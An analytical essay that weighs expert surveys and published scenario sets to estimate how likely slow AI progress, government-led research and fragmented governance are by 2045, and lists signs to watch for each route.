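| Plateau (to 2029) | Levels off in 2026 | US–China trade war, some cooperation on biosecurity | Companies, with more public money in Europe | Lack of data, unreliable agents, loss of funding |
| Separate Silos (to 2040) | Not specified | Several economic and security blocs | Not specified | No AI slowdown specified |

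In February 2026, the OECD also published four scenarios for 2030, including one called "Progress Slows". They describe how AI itself might develop and serve as a baseline for studying its effects, so they add little about who might lead the research.

Common explanations for slow progress are shortages of data, chips or money, and rivalry between the United States and China. But rivalry is equally compatible with fast progress. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes a future in which AI matches the impact of the industrial revolution within years, while the US government rations Europe's access to compute.

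The CEPS scenario is the only slow future in the table in which governments lead research. The British set nearly reverses this pairing of slow progress and government leadership. Companies lead in both of its slow scenarios, while in two of the faster ones, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", the US government steers what the leading companies develop and how people use it, without owning the companies. This fits the idea that governments take a closer interest in AI as it becomes more powerful.

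Even if progress is slow, AI may replace workers rather than complement them. In "Slow Burn", AI mostly complements workers and displaces only the most junior ones. "Open Frontier" has equally capable AI, but open models, which anyone can download and adapt, make it cheaper and more widely used, leading firms in technology, finance and professional services to lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

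"Slow" also means very different things in these exercises. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. People are still better at open-ended work, such as setting strategy, negotiating and building relationships. "Slow Burn" is the slowest scenario that the British office considered plausible for 2030, yet its AI is well ahead of the "meagre AI" that CEPS participants imagined for 2045.

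"Plateau" describes a slow scenario that quickly went out of date. In it, progress has levelled off by late 2026 and companies can't raise the money to train larger models. But AI was still improving steadily in September 2026, and the largest technology companies had raised their spending plans, which rules out one early path to slow AI. The British scenarios, published a year or so later, put the slowdown after 2028.

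The British office gives no probabilities, but in its key findings it expects competition between countries to continue and spheres of influence to emerge, which supports the fragmented governance in the CEPS scenario. It also expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI, which counts against both government leadership and a market of small specialists.

### How likely is slow progress by itself?

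Forecasters have studied the pace of AI far more than who will lead it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups to give probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. The groups were economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

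In the slow scenario, AI assists people. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

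The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for the slow one. That figure overstates the chance of the world CEPS describes, because even the slow scenario requires quite strong AI. A respondent could choose "slow" for a 2030 in which AI did far more than the CEPS participants expected. According to the Government Office for Science, the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability by February 2026. On that measure, the software part of the slow scenario arrived four years early, but METR's test tasks are tidier than real freelance jobs, and household robots are further from what the scenario describes.

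Progress would also have to stay slow after 2030. If each year brought a 5% chance of a breakthrough that ended the slowdown, a figure invented for illustration, the slowdown would have a 46% chance of lasting from 2030 to 2045 (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). Multiplying this by the economists' 38.6% for a slow 2030 gives about 18%. Including slowdowns that began after 2030 would raise the estimate somewhat.

### A vote share that looked like a probability

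The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with that survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters who answer questions every month. In 2025 the panel considered similar slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to say in 2030 that the slow scenario fitted best and 23% to choose the rapid one (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

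The institute first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected the wording after critics objected. If an expert was certain that AI would progress moderately, but also certain that 28% of the panel would call the progress slow, the expert would answer 28% even though their own probability of slow progress was zero. The economists' 38.6% is better evidence because their survey asked for probabilities directly.

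### Dates for AGI

The CEPS scenario also assumes that there is no AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that person's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

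The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

These answers allow a rough estimate for 2045. If the chance rises evenly between 2039 and 2050, it reaches about 39% in 2045. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives 31%, so the chance that AGI is still absent in 2045 is about 69%. Combining median answers this way is crude, but it suggests that, under this definition, the absence of AGI is one of the scenario's safer assumptions. CEPS quotes OpenAI's less demanding definition, which AI would probably meet sooner.

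Twenty years of very fast progress could also fail to produce AGI. A system that outperformed the best programmers, lawyers and accountants but made a poor head teacher would not count as AGI. The 69% therefore can't be used as the probability of slow progress.

Experts in the same survey forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity), 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined, and 30% to level 7 (a technology of the decade, such as credit cards) or lower. Slow AI could still reach level 8 if people used it widely enough, as they did electricity.

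Human labour could remain central even if AI advances rapidly. Experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected that, in this case, the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop. Most adults would still be in the workforce, so employment alone would be a poor sign of which scenario had arrived.

### How earlier forecasts fared

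The panel's forecasts of AI ability have tended to look cautious. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, the record had made about 84% of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

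Experts have also raised their expectations. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%. However, forecasts about society may be more accurate than forecasts about benchmarks, because firms and governments change more slowly than AI models.

Forecasts have changed a lot over longer periods. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a study published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. They leave open whether researchers were learning from events or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. That habit can't explain the 2061 date, which was more than 40 years away at the time.

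Some forecasters expect much faster progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, describes AI surpassing people within a few years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that three of the group's researchers moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, and two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. If these forecasters are right, the slower scenario will be impossible well before 2045. But they revised their dates in both directions within about a year, which shows how much such forecasts depend on the latest results.

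Slow progress up to 2045 is thus a minority expectation, but a plausible one. Slow progress combined with government-led research and fragmented global governance is much less likely, probably a few per cent, because these forecasts give no reason to expect governments to take over directing research. Someone who trusts the CEPS experts' causal reasoning could defend a figure closer to 10%.

### A crash followed by a public rescue

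The scenario would become more likely if one event could cause several of its features at once, and a market crash is the most obvious candidate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some members of the LEAP panel already attributed high valuations and data-centre construction to a bubble.

In "Slow Burn", a correction in 2028 cuts off credit and many start-ups collapse, but the large technology companies survive. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered. In the gentler of the two endings to "Plateau", AI shares plunge in 2027 and investors return during 2028. Companies remain in charge after both crashes, which are far shorter than the slower scenario requires.

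Governments would have to use the crash to change who sets the goals. They could buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners and reserve them for hospitals and universities, or attach research conditions to a bailout. Past rescues suggest they might not. The US government owned about 61% of General Motors after its bankruptcy in 2009, largely let its managers run the business, and sold its last shares in 2013. When the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, it didn't ask for a board seat.

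A rescue would probably keep governance divided, since each government would save its own companies. The effect of a rescue on workers is less certain, because firms under financial pressure look for ways to cut staff.

### A shortage of chips

"Open Frontier" describes a supply shock most clearly. In its scenario, export controls and conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of compute, so businesses turn to cheaper open models that need less of it. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe.

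A shock like this would produce both slow growth and divided governance. It could also strengthen governments, because someone would have to decide who got the remaining chips. But a health ministry would compete with the armed forces for them, and during a conflict the armed forces would probably win. Governments would then drive research, but not for the missions that make the slower scenario attractive.

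The chip shortage would also have to last until 2045, but the loss of a chip factory could by itself hold AI back only until a replacement opened in the early 2030s. Even with a shortage, AI might replace workers rather than augment them, since "Open Frontier" combines scarce chips with significant layoffs.

### State control after an incident

A disaster could persuade governments to take charge of AI research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. Experts saw even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together, these answers imply about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035.

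Governments may act before that happens. In the same survey, from May and June 2026, the median estimate was a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this as a restricted release because the models had already been released.

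An order like that deepens the division between countries because it sorts users by nationality. But it only controls who may use a model and leaves the company to choose its own research. It wouldn't slow training unless lost revenue left the company with less to spend. A frightened government might go further and take over a laboratory. It would then probably prioritize security, and it might speed up the work to stay ahead of rivals.

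This route therefore preserves divided governance and could bring government-driven research, but whether growth was slow would depend on what the government wanted. People might keep more of their work if fewer firms could use the best models, but this side effect of restricting access would end if the restrictions were lifted.

### An agreement to slow down

Governments could also choose slow growth. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In August, it published tentative proposals for regulating the pace of American AI.

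An international slowdown would conflict with the scenario's premise, because governance isn't wholly fragmented if countries agree on a common limit. A narrow agreement would fit the scenario better. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 while they remained divided on most other issues. Two AI blocs could similarly limit the largest training runs but keep separate rules for medical software, privacy and schools.

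Even then, companies could keep choosing their own research goals below the limit. Governments would lead research only if they also funded missions, perhaps with chips the agreement had left idle. This is the only one of the four routes that could keep growth slow for two decades on purpose, but it also most clearly contradicts the assumption of fragmented governance.

### Signs to watch

Each route would produce signs before it changed the pace of AI. The table lists one sign for each route and its status in late 2026.

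| Route | Sign | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash and public rescue | The largest technology companies cut their spending plans, and governments attach research goals to a bailout | Companies raised their plans during the year |
| Chip shortage | The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter stops growing | Still growing about 2.5-fold a year, though export rules tightened in November |
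| State control | A government blocks a model's release or sets a laboratory's research goals | The US restricted foreign access to two released models in June, and its September accord with companies is voluntary |
| Agreed slowdown | The United States and China accept a limit on training that each can verify | An incident channel and a dialogue, but no limit |

A change in one of these signs would be weak evidence about public missions. To find out whether the slower scenario is approaching, a government could measure the share of AI computing power used for publicly chosen research goals. The public pledges of 2026 suggest that this share is small. If it were still below 10% in 2035, governments would not have led AI research for half of the period the scenario covers, and a later surge in public research could hardly make up for that.
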